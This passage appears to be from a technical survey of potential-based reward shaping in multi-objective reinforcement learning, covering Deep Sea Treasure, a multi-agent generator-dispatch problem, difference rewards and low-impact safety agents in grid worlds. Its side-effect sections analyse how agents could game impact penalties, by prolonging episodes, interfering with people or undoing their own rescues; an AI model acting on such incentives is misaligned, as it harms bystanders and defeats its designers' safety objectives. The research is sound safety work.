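Mannion and colleagues compared sets of policies by their hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. They chose 25 moves and no treasure as the reference point, a result worse than that of any sensible policy. Each policy's result and the reference point are opposite corners of a rectangle, which contains the results between them that are slower and poorer than the policy's. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

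The policy that fetches 124 in 19 moves covers a rectangle 6 wide and 124 high, with an area of 744. The policy that fetches 1 in a single move covers a strip 24 wide and 1 high. Because 6 units of that strip overlap the first rectangle, the second policy adds 18, bringing the total to 762. All ten policies together cover 1155 in the original version and 2166 in the convex one.

The reference point strongly affects what share of the maximum area a set of policies covers. The two end policies cover 66 per cent here, but would cover 96 per cent with a reference point at 100 moves. The treasure values also vary between papers. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a convex version with treasures from 0.7 to 23.7. With a reference point of 25 moves, the complete front of that version would cover only about 402, so a score of 2166 can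 be interpreted only for the version that Mannion and his co-authors used.

### What shaping changed for the submarine

In the convex version, all three groups reached the maximum of 2166 and found all ten policies. The good potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it. According to a two-page summary by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies*, training lasted 3,000 episodes and every group had reached the maximum by episode 1,200.

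In the original version, all three groups stopped at 762 with the same two policies, one going to the nearest treasure and the other to the largest. Under a weighted sum, the nearest treasure scores highest when the weight on treasure is below about 0.128, and the largest scores highest when it is above. Shaping subtracts the same amount from both scores, so the switch stays at the same weight and no other treasure ever scores highest.

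With the good potential, the hypervolume rose above 762 for a time during training and then fell back. The potential had drawn the submarine along the sea floor, where it found treasures in the concave part of the front, so some of its early trips were Pareto-optimal policies that a weighted sum cannot select. As random moves became rarer, the learners returned to the policies they scored highest, at the two ends of the front. Shaping therefore changes only which policies the agent tries during training. It doesn't damage the front, but it doesn't enable weighted sums to select policies in the concave part either.

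These results agree with the proof, but they are a weak check on the rule about final potentials. In the good potential, each treasure square has a potential equal to its treasure's value, which the extra final step has to cancel. Without that step, every treasure would count double. Doubling one objective is equivalent to changing the weights, so a sweep over 100 weightings would still have found the same policies, and the final scores would not have shown the mistake.

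### Ten generators and a day's electricity

In the second test, several learning agents act at once. Ten generators must meet electricity demand in every hour of a day while keeping down both fuel costs and emissions of pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Researchers had already tackled this scheduling problem with other optimisation methods. Mannion and colleagues assigned a learning agent to each of nine generators. Every hour, each agent observes how much demand has changed and how much power its generator produced in the previous hour, then chooses one of 101 output levels. The tenth generator has no agent and produces whatever power is still needed, including enough to cover losses in the transmission lines.

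Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output, and a limit on how much its output may change from one hour to the next. The simulator prevents the nine agents from choosing outputs that break these limits. The balancing generator's output depends on the agents' choices, so a third objective penalises the agents whenever their combined decisions push that generator past its limits.

All nine agents receive the same reward, a weighted sum of total cost, total emissions and the penalty with a minus sign in front. The penalty has a weight of 0.5. Cost and emissions share the other half, in five different proportions between 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2. Here, Mannion and colleagues applied their potentials to the weighted sum and tried three:

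- High: all nine agents should prefer high outputs.
- Low: all nine should prefer low outputs, which leaves more work for the balancing generator.
- Mixed: five agents should keep their generators near full power to cover the constant part of demand, and the other four should produce little until demand peaks.

In the first experiment, the agents trained for 20,000 simulated days, with each day as one episode. In the second, they ran without a break for 480,000 hours, with cost and emissions weighted equally. The first half was for training and the second half was the test. Each experiment had 30 runs. The table shows the totals from the second experiment as daily averages.

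| Shaping | Hypervolume in first experiment (×10¹¹, lower is better) | Daily cost in second experiment ($ million) | Daily emissions in second experiment (thousand lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.86 | 2.754 | 389 |
| Mixed | 9.99 | 2.797 | 382 |
| None | 10.57 | 2.824 | 406 |
| Low | 12.66 | 2.959 | 568 |

The agents are minimising cost and emissions, and a lower hypervolume is better, unlike in Deep Sea Treasure. In the first experiment, the high and mixed potentials both did significantly better than no shaping and did not differ significantly from each other. The best policies found with the high potential dominated the best found with any of the other rewards. The low potential sped up learning at first but ended significantly worse than no shaping.

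In the second experiment, the high potential gave the lowest cost and the mixed potential the lowest emissions. Both beat the unshaped reward on both objectives. All these differences were significant. The weights were the same throughout, so the choice of potential decided which compromise between cost and emissions the generators reached. A failure by the program to cancel the final potential cannot explain this result, because the experiment had no final hour and therefore no final potential.

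The formulas for the high and low potentials seem to contradict their names. As printed, the "high" potential falls when a generator's output rises, and the "low" potential rises with it. This may be a misprint, but until someone checks, the results are better evidence that the choice of potential matters than that high outputs explain the difference. The published scores also cover only cost and emissions, so we can't tell from them how often the balancing generator broke its limits, which is the part of the problem closest to a safety objective.

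### Why a group can settle on a different compromise

The proof about the front also covers groups of agents. A joint policy, which specifies how every agent acts, has one return vector, and shaping shifts all these vectors together. However, separate learners each look for the best response to what the others are doing, rather than searching for the best joint policy. If their policies stop changing, they have usually reached a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be much worse than others.

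In a simple example, two generators can each burn coal or gas. If both burn coal, the cost is 2 and the emissions are 6. If both burn gas, the cost is 6 and the emissions are 2. If they burn different fuels, a third generator has to run inefficiently to balance them, and cost and emissions are both 10. At equal weights, cost and emissions add up to 8 for either matching choice and 20 for a mismatch. Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, and both lie on the Pareto front.

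Now the designer adds a potential that favours burning gas. Switching to gas brings an immediate shaping reward, which later shaping terms cancel. Early in training, the agents haven't yet learned about the cancellation, so both try gas more often than they otherwise would. Each learns that gas is the best response to a partner that burns gas. By the time their estimates include the cancellation, neither would gain by switching back to coal on its own. If the potential had favoured coal, they would probably have settled on coal.

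A group can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than another outcome on every objective. Suppose that burning gas causes emissions of 7 instead of 2. The gas pair is now worse than the coal pair on both objectives, but its total is 13, and if only one generator switched to coal, the total would rise to 20, so neither switches. The low potential may have led the nine agents to an equilibrium of this kind.

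Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria. Lu (2014) also proved this for games in which the agents' rewards may differ, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Neither result determines which equilibrium the agents will reach. A potential acts like a set of starting values, which a single learner can eventually correct for. But in a group, each agent's environment includes the other learners, so their early choices affect what it learns, and its response then affects what they learn.

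With one agent, a bad potential only slows training, but with a group it can make the final result worse. Mannion and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this effect by choosing potentials that lead the agents to the compromise a user prefers. A designer could also change the outcome by accident, since picking the high potential merely to speed up learning also leads to a cheaper and slightly dirtier power supply than the mixed potential would have produced.

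### Paying each agent for its own contribution

Part of the difficulty is that all nine agents receive the same number. If one agent saves $500 in an hour while another wastes $700, both of them see costs rise by $200. The first agent has no way of knowing that it acted well. Difference rewards address this problem, which researchers call credit assignment. Agent i receives

D_i = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the reward for the whole system and G₋ᵢ is what that reward would have been without the agent's contribution. For a generator, "without its contribution" means that its output stayed as it was in the previous hour. The first agent is now $500 better off and the second $700 worse off.

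*Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with potential-based shaping. It also proved that difference rewards preserve the ranking of an agent's actions on every objective, because G₋ᵢ doesn't depend on the agent's current action and so subtracting it changes the reward for each action by the same amount.

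That guarantee is narrower than the one for potentials, because it covers only the immediate reward in a given state and assumes that actions have predictable effects. It may not hold for an agent's long-term return. In the power problem, G₋ᵢ depends on the generator's output in the previous hour, which the agent chose. Its current action therefore changes what the program subtracts an hour later, and the proof doesn't cover the sum of such rewards over a day.

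The first comparison used a problem for which Mannion and colleagues could calculate the true front. Fifty tourists, 35 of one type and 15 of another, are spread across five sections of a beach. Each tourist decides once whether to stay or move to a neighbouring section. One objective rewards sections for having close to three visitors, the ideal number, and the other rewards an even mixture of the two types. With so many tourists, the best arrangements crowd most of them into one section and leave the other four uncrowded. A simple potential steered every tourist towards the middle section, and a less useful one steered them towards an even spread. A larger version had 100 tourists and an ideal number of five.

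| Reward | Pareto-optimal outcomes found, 50 tourists (of 12) | Pareto-optimal outcomes found, 100 tourists (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 12 | 16 |
| Shared reward, potential for the middle section | 10 | 0 |
| Shared reward, potential for spreading out | 1 | 0 |
| Shared reward alone | 0 | 0 |

The table counts outcomes that appeared at any time during 50 training runs, whether or not the agents settled on them. Even by this measure, the shared reward alone never produced a Pareto-optimal outcome. Agents given the potential for the middle section found none in the larger problem either, but they came much closer, with an average hypervolume of 2.85 out of a possible 3.35, compared with 2.16 for the shared reward alone and 3.32 for difference rewards. With the advice to spread out, the average was 1.97, lower than with the shared reward alone.

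Mannion and colleagues then returned to the power station problem, this time with a single set of weights and 50 runs. They also tested a local reward, which scored each agent only on the cost and emissions of its own generator.

| Method | Daily cost ($ million) | Daily emissions (thousand lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 4.113 | 2,883 |
| Shared reward, low potential | 2.920 | 453 |
| Shared reward alone | 2.765 | 391 |
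| Shared reward, mixed potential | 2.772 | 375 |
| Shared reward, high potential | 2.718 | 368 |
| Difference reward | 2.664 | 333 |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 2.546 | 295 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.523 | 310 |

The local reward did by far the worst, with about seven times the emissions of the shared one, because each agent saved its own fuel in ways that harmed the system as a whole. Difference rewards did better than any of the potentials on both objectives. The last two rows come from earlier studies that searched directly for a good 24-hour schedule, without learning agents, and found cheaper and cleaner ones. The genetic algorithm's schedule cost about 5 per cent less than the result with difference rewards and had about 7 per cent lower emissions.

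The main argument for using learning agents is that they can adjust while the system is running. Mannion and colleagues tested this by making one of the nine generators, chosen at random, fail halfway through the 20,000 simulated days. The remaining generators had to meet the same demand. Agents with difference rewards settled on a stable new policy much sooner than the others. Agents with the high or mixed potentials also adapted faster, and reached better policies on average, than those with the shared reward alone.

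Difference rewards need more information than potentials. The designer must know the exact formula for the system's reward and what every agent is doing, and a central program must send each agent its own feedback. With a potential, an agent needs only the shared reward and its own potential function. When the information for a difference reward is unavailable, a program can estimate the comparison, but Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, warn that estimates have no guarantee and may alter both the equilibria and the Pareto-optimal solutions. The drawback of potentials is that someone has to devise a useful one, which gets harder as the problem grows.

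### Algorithms that learn many policies at once

Mapping a front by training a new agent for each of 100 weightings is slow. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) calls this approach an outer loop and contrasts it with algorithms that learn a set of policies directly. In 2017, Mannion and colleagues knew of no test of potential-based shaping with such algorithms and left it to future work.

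In theory, separate shaping should suit algorithms such as Pareto Q-learning. Once the values have converged, a state's potentials shift all the return vectors stored there by the same amount, so comparisons between the vectors do not change. But shaping can change scores that use a fixed reference point, such as hypervolume. Under the good potential in Deep Sea Treasure, the return for the nearest treasure drops from 1 to −5, below the reference level of zero. That policy no longer adds anything to the hypervolume, although it is still on the front. An algorithm that uses hypervolume to choose its actions would have to add the potential back first.

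Later researchers have found the submarine's missing policies by other means. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports a method that recovered all ten points of the concave front, while one of the methods it was compared with found only the two ends. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond, Mannion and colleagues, 2025) breaks the search for the front into a series of single-objective problems. Its algorithm is guaranteed to converge, and at each step it gives an upper limit on how far away any undiscovered Pareto-optimal solution can be.

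Researchers still work on shaping for several objectives, but potentials are no longer central to that work. *PRISM* (2026) lists the need to design potentials by hand as a limitation of the method. Thakar, in a 2026 doctoral abstract, proposes a multi-objective form of difference rewards for groups of agents that rarely receive feedback. Mannion and his co-authors had in mind combining potentials with an algorithm that learns the whole front, but this combination still appears largely untested.

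## Low-impact agents in grid worlds: a potential used as the safety objective

In the power station experiments, the designers wanted their potentials to guide the agents and then cancel. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, used the same formula to define the safety reward. Their potential measures damage to the environment, and the reward at each step is the change in that potential. These rewards must not cancel, because their total over the episode measures the damage the agent has done.

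### Penalising change in general

No designer can list everything that a robot should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested an "impact regularizer", a penalty on changes to the environment that would make an agent prefer to reach its goal with few side effects. The paper argues that side effects are bad on average because they disrupt a state of affairs that may reflect what people want. Side effects are also similar across tasks, so a single penalty might work for many of them. For example, knocking over furniture is a mistake whether the robot is carrying parcels or cleaning windows.

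Arbital's *Low impact* illustrates the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron long after it is full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and disturb as little else as possible. Victoria Krakovna, who works on side effects, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this research aims for a minimal kind of value alignment. Human values are hard to write down, but a general rule against large effects might prevent catastrophes even if the agent doesn't do exactly what people want.

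Vamplew and Foale's group were the first to treat low impact explicitly as a multi-objective problem. Their agent has one objective for its task and another for its impact, and it chooses actions with a non-linear rule instead of a weighted sum.

### Adding up the damage

Let the potential Φ(s) be 0 when nothing is out of order and negative when something is. The safety reward for moving from s to s′ is

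R_safety = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the rewards telescope as they did for the bicycle, and over an episode that ends in state s_T they add up to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The safety return is the damage at the start minus the damage at the end. Suppose the delivery robot knocks over a sign, which lowers the potential by 5, and later stands it up again, which raises the potential by 5. These changes cancel, so the sign has no net effect on the safety return. If the robot also breaks a vase worth 20 points, it can't undo the loss, and its safety return is −20. The robot therefore has a reason to repair what it can and to avoid damage it can't repair. It can't increase its return by knocking the sign over repeatedly, since each repair only restores the potential lost in the fall.

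The rule that terminal potentials must be zero would make this objective useless. The last step would cancel the penalties for all outstanding damage, and every policy would have the same safety return. The nonzero terminal potential that sent the robot through the fire door was a fault because the designer had meant the shaping only to help it learn, but here a nonzero terminal potential is the only thing that makes the safety return differ between policies.

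Using a potential also means the agent doesn't have to remember its past safety rewards. An agent with a non-linear utility generally has to know what rewards it has received so far, but past safety rewards always sum to Φ(s) − Φ(s₀), which the agent can work out from its current state. This fits the claim by Vamplew and colleagues that a potential simplifies the state space the algorithm must consider.

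### Discounting and late damage

When γ is below 1, the designer can choose between two versions of the safety reward, but neither keeps all the properties above. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and a vase is worth 1 point.

If the reward is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), discounting makes the penalty for damage smaller the later it happens. Breaking a vase on the first step lowers the return by 1, while breaking it on the twenty-first lowers it by only about 0.12. Repairs also no longer cancel damage exactly. Breaking something on the first step and mending it on the eleventh leaves a net penalty of 0.65, because the reward for mending is discounted over ten more steps than the penalty for breaking.

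If the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the form from the 1999 theorem, repairs again cancel damage exactly and the timing of the accident doesn't matter. The safety return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the penalty depends on the length of the episode. The penalty for an unrepaired vase is 0.35 if the episode lasts 10 steps and 0.12 if it lasts 20. The agent in effect earns back 0.1 points on every step that the vase stays broken, so it can reduce its penalty by prolonging the episode. In a task that never ends, the penalty disappears. This is policy invariance, which the designer of a safety objective doesn't want.

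Experiments in the grid worlds below have used γ = 1, which avoids both problems. It works because the episodes are short.

### Four small worlds and a hidden score

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) concisely describes the four test worlds and reuses them in its experiments.

Two of the grid worlds have the same layout, a row of five squares with a supply of bottles at one end and a delivery point at the other. The agent must deliver two bottles and can carry one or both at a time. When it carries both, it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each square between the ends. The agent can pick up a dropped bottle in UnbreakableBottles but not in BreakableBottles, where bottles break when dropped.

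In Sokoban, named after a Japanese puzzle game about pushing boxes, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a longer route by pushing it sideways, which it can undo. In Doors, the agent can go around through a long corridor or open doors and go straight through.

The agent receives a task reward and a safety reward, and the experimenters judge it by a hidden performance function. They took this method from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds that includes a Sokoban-like puzzle about irreversible side effects. The hidden score is the task return minus a penalty based on the world's final state. The penalty is 50 for each bottle on the floor, 25 for each wall the box touches, and 10 for each open door.

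This is a fairly easy test, because the same people chose the potential and the hidden penalty, and both respond to the same bottles, boxes and doors. Good results show that the agent can learn from the potential and act on it, but not that a general measure of change would detect a harm nobody had thought of.

### Doors, step by step

In Doors, the agent receives −1 on the task objective for each step before the last and 50 for reaching the goal. The potential is 0 if all doors are closed and −1 if any is open. The agent has three sensible plans.

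| Plan | Steps | Task return | Safety return | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around the corridor | 10 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Go through and leave two doors open | 6 | 45 | −1 | 25 |
| Go through and close both doors | 8 | 43 | 0 | 43 |

An agent that maximises only the task return leaves the doors open. An agent that maximises the sum of the two returns also leaves them open, because 45 − 1 is more than 43. It would close them only if safety were weighted more than twice as heavily as the task. An agent that requires a safety return of 0 rejects the plan that leaves the doors open and takes the faster of the other two, which also has the best hidden score.

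Later accounts of these worlds differ on the safety reward. In one, the agent loses a point on every step for which a door is open. In another, it receives the change in the potential, so it loses a point when it opens a door and regains the point when it has closed them all. The two rewards lead to different behaviour. With a penalty on every step, the agent loses some safety reward if it goes through the doors, however quickly it closes them, so it goes around the corridor if safety is weighted heavily enough, for a hidden score of 41.

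Final scores from later experiments show that the safety reward was the change in potential. When the experimenters multiplied this reward by 10 or by 100 and added it to the task reward, the agents finished with a hidden score of 43, having gone through the doors and closed them. Closing the doors makes sense only if it cancelled the penalty for opening them. The title of the 2021 paper also implies that the reward was the change in potential, and the documentation for Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of the bottle worlds, describes a "potential-based penalty" for bottles left on the ground.

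### How the agent learns and chooses

The agents learn with Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that passes each correction back to earlier decisions. A general version appears in Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. For every state and action, the agent stores a vector of Q-values, here one number for the task and one for safety. A single step of learning goes like this:

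1. The agent acts, observes the next state and receives a vector of rewards, which it adds to its running total for the episode.
2. For each action now available, it adds the Q-values to the running total. This gives an estimate of the return for the whole episode on each objective.
3. It applies its selection rule to these estimates and finds the best action. It may still take another one in order to explore.
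4. It corrects its old Q-values as in ordinary Q-learning, separately for each objective, using the best action from step 3.
5. It applies a weaker version of the same correction to the decisions that led up to this one. If it is about to explore, it then clears the record of those decisions, because what follows no longer reflects its own policy.

With discounting, the agent also needs to know how many steps have passed, because that determines how much future rewards count relative to those already received. Vamplew and Watkins's group believe that earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning had not identified this requirement.

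The 2021 experiments compared several lexicographic selection rules with an ordinary agent that learned from the task reward alone. Later researchers adopted one of these rules as their baseline, the thresholded lexicographic ordering from the first section with the threshold on safety. A fuller version sets thresholds on both objectives. Under this version, the agent tries to bring each objective up to its threshold before pursuing more of either, so a poor result on one matters more than a very good result on the other.

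### What the agents learned

The table shows final hidden scores from the later experiments. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes per run, over 100 runs. The first agent maximised the plain sum of the task and safety objectives, and the second used a threshold on safety.

| World | Plain sum | Threshold on safety |
|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.7 | 43.6 |
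| Sokoban | −4.0 | 40.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 |

We can work out what the agents did from most of these scores. In BreakableBottles, carrying one bottle at a time takes 14 steps. Each delivery earns 25 and each step costs 1, so the score is 50 − 14 = 36, which matches the thresholded agent's result. Carrying both takes only 6 steps and scores 44 if nothing falls, but a bottle falls on about 27 per cent of trips. The agent then has to go back for another and finishes with a hidden score of −15. The average is about 28, close to the result for the plain sum. On the task objective alone, carrying both still averages about 41.6, compared with 36 for carrying one at a time, and the expected safety loss of 0.27 points is too small to outweigh that advantage.

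In UnbreakableBottles, both agents carry two bottles and pick up any that fall. They drop 0.3 bottles per trip on average and spend one extra step on each, which gives 44 − 0.3 = 43.7. The potential had the intended effect here. With the same safety reward, the agent learns that a fall matters little in this world, though it should deter the agent in the other.

The score of −4 in Sokoban comes from a five-step route that leaves the box in the corner. The thresholded agent took eleven steps and left the box clear of the walls.

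In the three worlds where safety and speed conflict, the plain sum did no better than we would expect from an agent with no safety objective. The potential supplied the right information, but at this scale the agent also needed a selection rule that gave safety priority. In Doors, giving safety a heavier weight in the sum was enough instead.

In BreakableBottles, thresholds caused some agents to stop doing anything useful during training. An agent that has picked up two bottles can't put one down, and every move towards the delivery point risks dropping one. If that risk exceeds the threshold, the agent must take the safest action under the rule, which is to stay where it is. In some runs, progress on the task stalled at around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. By then the agents were exploring less and seldom picked up a second bottle.

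### Noisy estimates

The 2021 experiments also showed that non-linear selection rules work badly when the Q-values are noisy. Vamplew and colleagues describe this problem as previously unreported.

A learned Q-value is never exact. Suppose the safety threshold in BreakableBottles is −0.2. The true safety value of carrying two bottles is −0.271, so this option should fail. But with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 0 after every clean trip and a tenth of the way towards −1 after every breakage. Three consecutive clean trips, which happen nearly four times in ten, raise the estimate from −0.271 to −0.198. The agent then treats carrying two bottles as safe and chooses it because it is faster. The next breakage lowers the estimate to −0.278, and the option fails again. An error of 0.07 would hardly affect an agent that uses a weighted sum, but near a threshold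 it reverses the decision. Each reversal also changes what happens after earlier decisions, so their estimates become less stable too.

Ding, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reported slow and unstable learning with thresholds again in 2025, in other problems involving chance. By then, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues had begun to isolate the causes. One of their tests involved no learning. They gave the agent the true values of all ten Pareto-optimal policies in a version of Deep Sea Treasure, then artificially raised those values. Q-learning tends to overestimate in this way because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates and treats it as accurate. The agent made 1,000 choices under each of three rules, with new weights or a new threshold each time.

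Adding the same amount to every value had no effect on choices made with a weighted sum, because the policies stayed in the same order. With a threshold on time, even a very small addition caused many wrong choices, and larger additions made almost all choices wrong. The Chebyshev rule made more mistakes than the weighted sum but fewer than the threshold. In one case the threshold was 13 moves, so a policy that fetched 18.5 points of treasure in 14 moves should have failed. With 2.5 added to each value, it seemed to take 11.5 moves and rose from eighth place to first. When the additions differed between policies, the weighted sum made mistakes too, but far fewer than the threshold.

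The thresholded objective in that test was time. If it had been safety, overestimates would have led the agent to accept policies that are slightly too dangerous, which is worse than being slightly too cautious.

Averaging is a second cause. In another example, the utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and either outcome has a utility of 9. But the agent learns the average vector, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it prefers an action that always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. At learning rates of up to 0.7, all but one of the trials ended with this wrong choice.

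The same error can occur in a deterministic world. If two later actions have equal utility and the agent picks between them at random, the randomness affects the values of earlier actions. Always breaking ties in favour of the lower-numbered action prevented the wrong result in 1,493 trials, almost 30 per cent of the total. Other trials still went wrong, probably because the agent's preferred action changed during learning.

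Vamplew and Watkins's group suggest that the agent could learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. They also point to a method by Cai and colleagues (2023), which computes the utility of the rewards collected so far and rewards the agent with the change in that utility at each step. This is the same construction as the damage potential, and the changes add up to the utility of the whole episode. The agent then learns a single number, so it no longer has the separate Q-values that would help it explain its choices.

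### A penalty on the final state, or some slack in the task

In 2022, Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate proposed distance-impact penalties, which bring the same idea into a single reward. Let d(s) be the distance between the current state and a reference state, such as the way the agent found the world. At each step, the designer subtracts β times the increase in this distance. The sum telescopes again, so without discounting the total penalty depends only on the final impact:

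G′ = G − β[d(s_T) − d(s₀)].

The penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged if every policy ends at the same distance from the reference state, if the task never ends and the designer uses the discounted form from the 1999 theorem with a bounded distance, or if β is too small, which in Doors means below 2. Conditions like these are a useful guarantee for a shaping reward, but under them a safety penalty fails to restrain the agent.

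Saisubramanian and colleagues reversed the priorities in 2020. The task comes first, but the designer sets a slack, which is the amount of task return the agent may give up to reduce side effects. In Doors, the best possible task return is 45. With a slack of 1, every plan the agent may consider leaves a door open, but with a slack of 2, it can close both. A slack is easier to explain to a customer than a weight, since "up to two steps slower" is easy to understand. However, a slack limits how much return the agent gives up, not how much damage it does, so an agent with a slack of 2 will cause a disaster if avoiding it would take three extra steps.

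### Choosing what counts as damage

Vamplew and colleagues say that their safety reward is independent of the task and doesn't rely on people to specify a suitable reward. But someone still has to decide which differences between states count. In Doors, the potential takes open doors into account but ignores the agent's position, which is sensible because the agent has to move. A measure that counted every difference would also penalise success. In a real building, the designer would have to weigh an open door against a scratched floor, which requires the kind of judgement about human priorities that a general measure was supposed to avoid. *Low impact agency* (2023) finds the approach promising, at least in the medium term, but says that even defining low impact involves many unsolved problems.

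*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a measure that needs less of this judgement. It compares the states the agent can still reach with those reachable from a baseline, and penalises any loss. When a box is stuck in a corner, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so the penalty is large even if nobody has told the agent that boxes matter. Leaving a door open makes almost no states unreachable, because anyone can close it. The measure would therefore penalise the damage in Sokoban but give the agent little reason to close the doors, although the hidden score deducts 10 points for each one left open. It could also fail to penalise a reversible nuisance that the agent repeats all day.

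A related weakness of the damage potential is that it gives no overall penalty for damage the agent has put right by the end of the episode. This is reasonable for a sign, but not for a customer who was injured and later recovered.

### The baseline, interference and offsetting

Measuring damage also requires a baseline to compare the current state with. In the four worlds, the baseline is the starting state, which works because nothing moves except the agent and what it touches. In a department store, a customer may buy a vase while the robot is at work. The vase is then missing compared with the starting state, so the robot's safety return falls. The robot can prevent this fall by blocking the customer's way to the till. Krakovna and colleagues warn of this incentive to interfere, in which an agent tries to prevent irreversible changes even when other agents cause them. They separate the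 choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it, because each can create bad incentives.

An alternative baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The robot then has no reason to stop the customer from buying the vase, since the customer would have bought it anyway. But this baseline may give an agent a reason to offset its own good work. Suppose an agent's task is to rescue a vase moving along a conveyor belt towards a drop. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as an impact. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then remove the impact by putting the vase back on the belt. A potential that counts broken vases relative to the starting state avoids this mistake, because the vase was intact at the start.

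A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back on the belt. In Doors, however, this baseline also removes the incentive to undo changes. Doing nothing leaves an open door open, so closing it brings no benefit at best and counts as a new change at worst. If the penalty for opening a door is low, the agent leaves both doors open. If it is high, the agent walks around them. It never chooses the best plan, which is to close the doors behind it. Agents close doors and put the vase back on the belt for the same reason, that undoing a change cancels its penalty, so a baseline that prevents one behaviour tends to prevent the other.

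*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out tasks people may want later, an ability that side effects reduce. On its own, this reward would encourage interference. For example, the agent might stop someone from buying a vase because the sale would make some later tasks impossible. The method therefore ignores tasks that would have been impossible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. In worlds without chance events, this provably removes the incentive to interfere, and tests in grid worlds supported the result. The designer still has to choose the default policy and the range of future tasks. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise traces the main open problems to basic design decisions like these.

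Delayed effects are a particular problem for the damage potential because it doesn't measure anything that happens after the last step. If the robot leaves a vase rocking on the edge of a shelf and reaches its destination before the vase falls, its safety return is zero. Some methods simulate many further steps in which the agent does nothing, then measure the damage at the end. The agent then needs a model of its environment that can predict the fall.

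## Thresholds and curved utilities: where shaping changes the choice

Mannion and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto front intact, but an agent still has to choose one policy from that front. The thresholded agents in the grid worlds chose by comparing safety with a fixed threshold. Shaping changes the safety values but not the threshold, so the agent may choose a different policy even though the front keeps its shape. Vamplew and colleagues warned of this risk in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* but didn't work out an example. The examples and repairs below are derived from the definitions and are not published results.

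### How a potential moves a threshold

*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) learns policies for many thresholds at once. To apply the thresholded rule, the agent replaces each safety Q-value with min(Q, t), where t is the threshold, and takes the action with the highest result. If actions tie, it chooses the one with the highest task value.

Suppose the threshold is −4 and the agent has two actions. The careful one has a safety value of −2 and a task value of 5, and the hasty one has −6 and 8. The clipped safety values are −4 and −6, so the agent takes the careful action. Now suppose the designer shapes the safety objective with a potential of −3 in this state. Shaping subtracts the state's potential from every Q-value in that state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that this term doesn't depend on the action. Subtracting −3 raises the safety values to +1 and −3. Both now clip to −4,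 so the agent chooses by task value and takes the hasty action. An agent that simply adds task and safety values scores the careful and hasty actions 3 and 2 before shaping and 6 and 5 after it, so it still takes the careful action.

The shaped agent behaves as if its threshold were t + Φ(s), here −7 instead of −4. A designer who wants to steer an agent away from dangerous states gives them low potentials, but a low potential makes the threshold more lenient in those states.

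The same thing happens to whole policies. The delivery robot with a threshold of −5 chose the corridor. Its choice now depends on the safety potential of its starting point:

| Starting potential | Shaped safety of showroom, corridor, outside | Threshold in effect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, −5, 0 | −5 | Corridor |
| −5 | −5, 0, 5 | −10 | Showroom |
| 5 | −15, −10, −5 | 0 | Outside |

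The three routes are on the front in every row. Shaping can also go wrong with only one reward if the utility is non-linear. Vamplew and colleagues discuss agents that should gather a set amount of something and no more, with the utility −|ω − G|, where ω is the target and G is the return. If the target is 10 and the starting potential is −3, the shaped return is 3 higher than the real one, so the agent stops at 7.

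### Cancelling the shift

One repair is to make the agent judge the whole episode instead of what remains of it. Let P be the discounted reward it has collected by the time it reaches state s at step t. If it now takes action a, its expected return for the episode is

V = P + γᵗQ(s, a).

Vamplew and colleagues use this sum in their general version of Q-learning. Shaping changes both parts of it. The shaping rewards collected so far telescope to γᵗΦ(s) − Φ(s₀), and the Q-value falls by Φ(s), provided that final potentials are zero. The shaped sum is therefore

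V′ = [P + γᵗΦ(s) − Φ(s₀)] + γᵗ[Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] = V − Φ(s₀).

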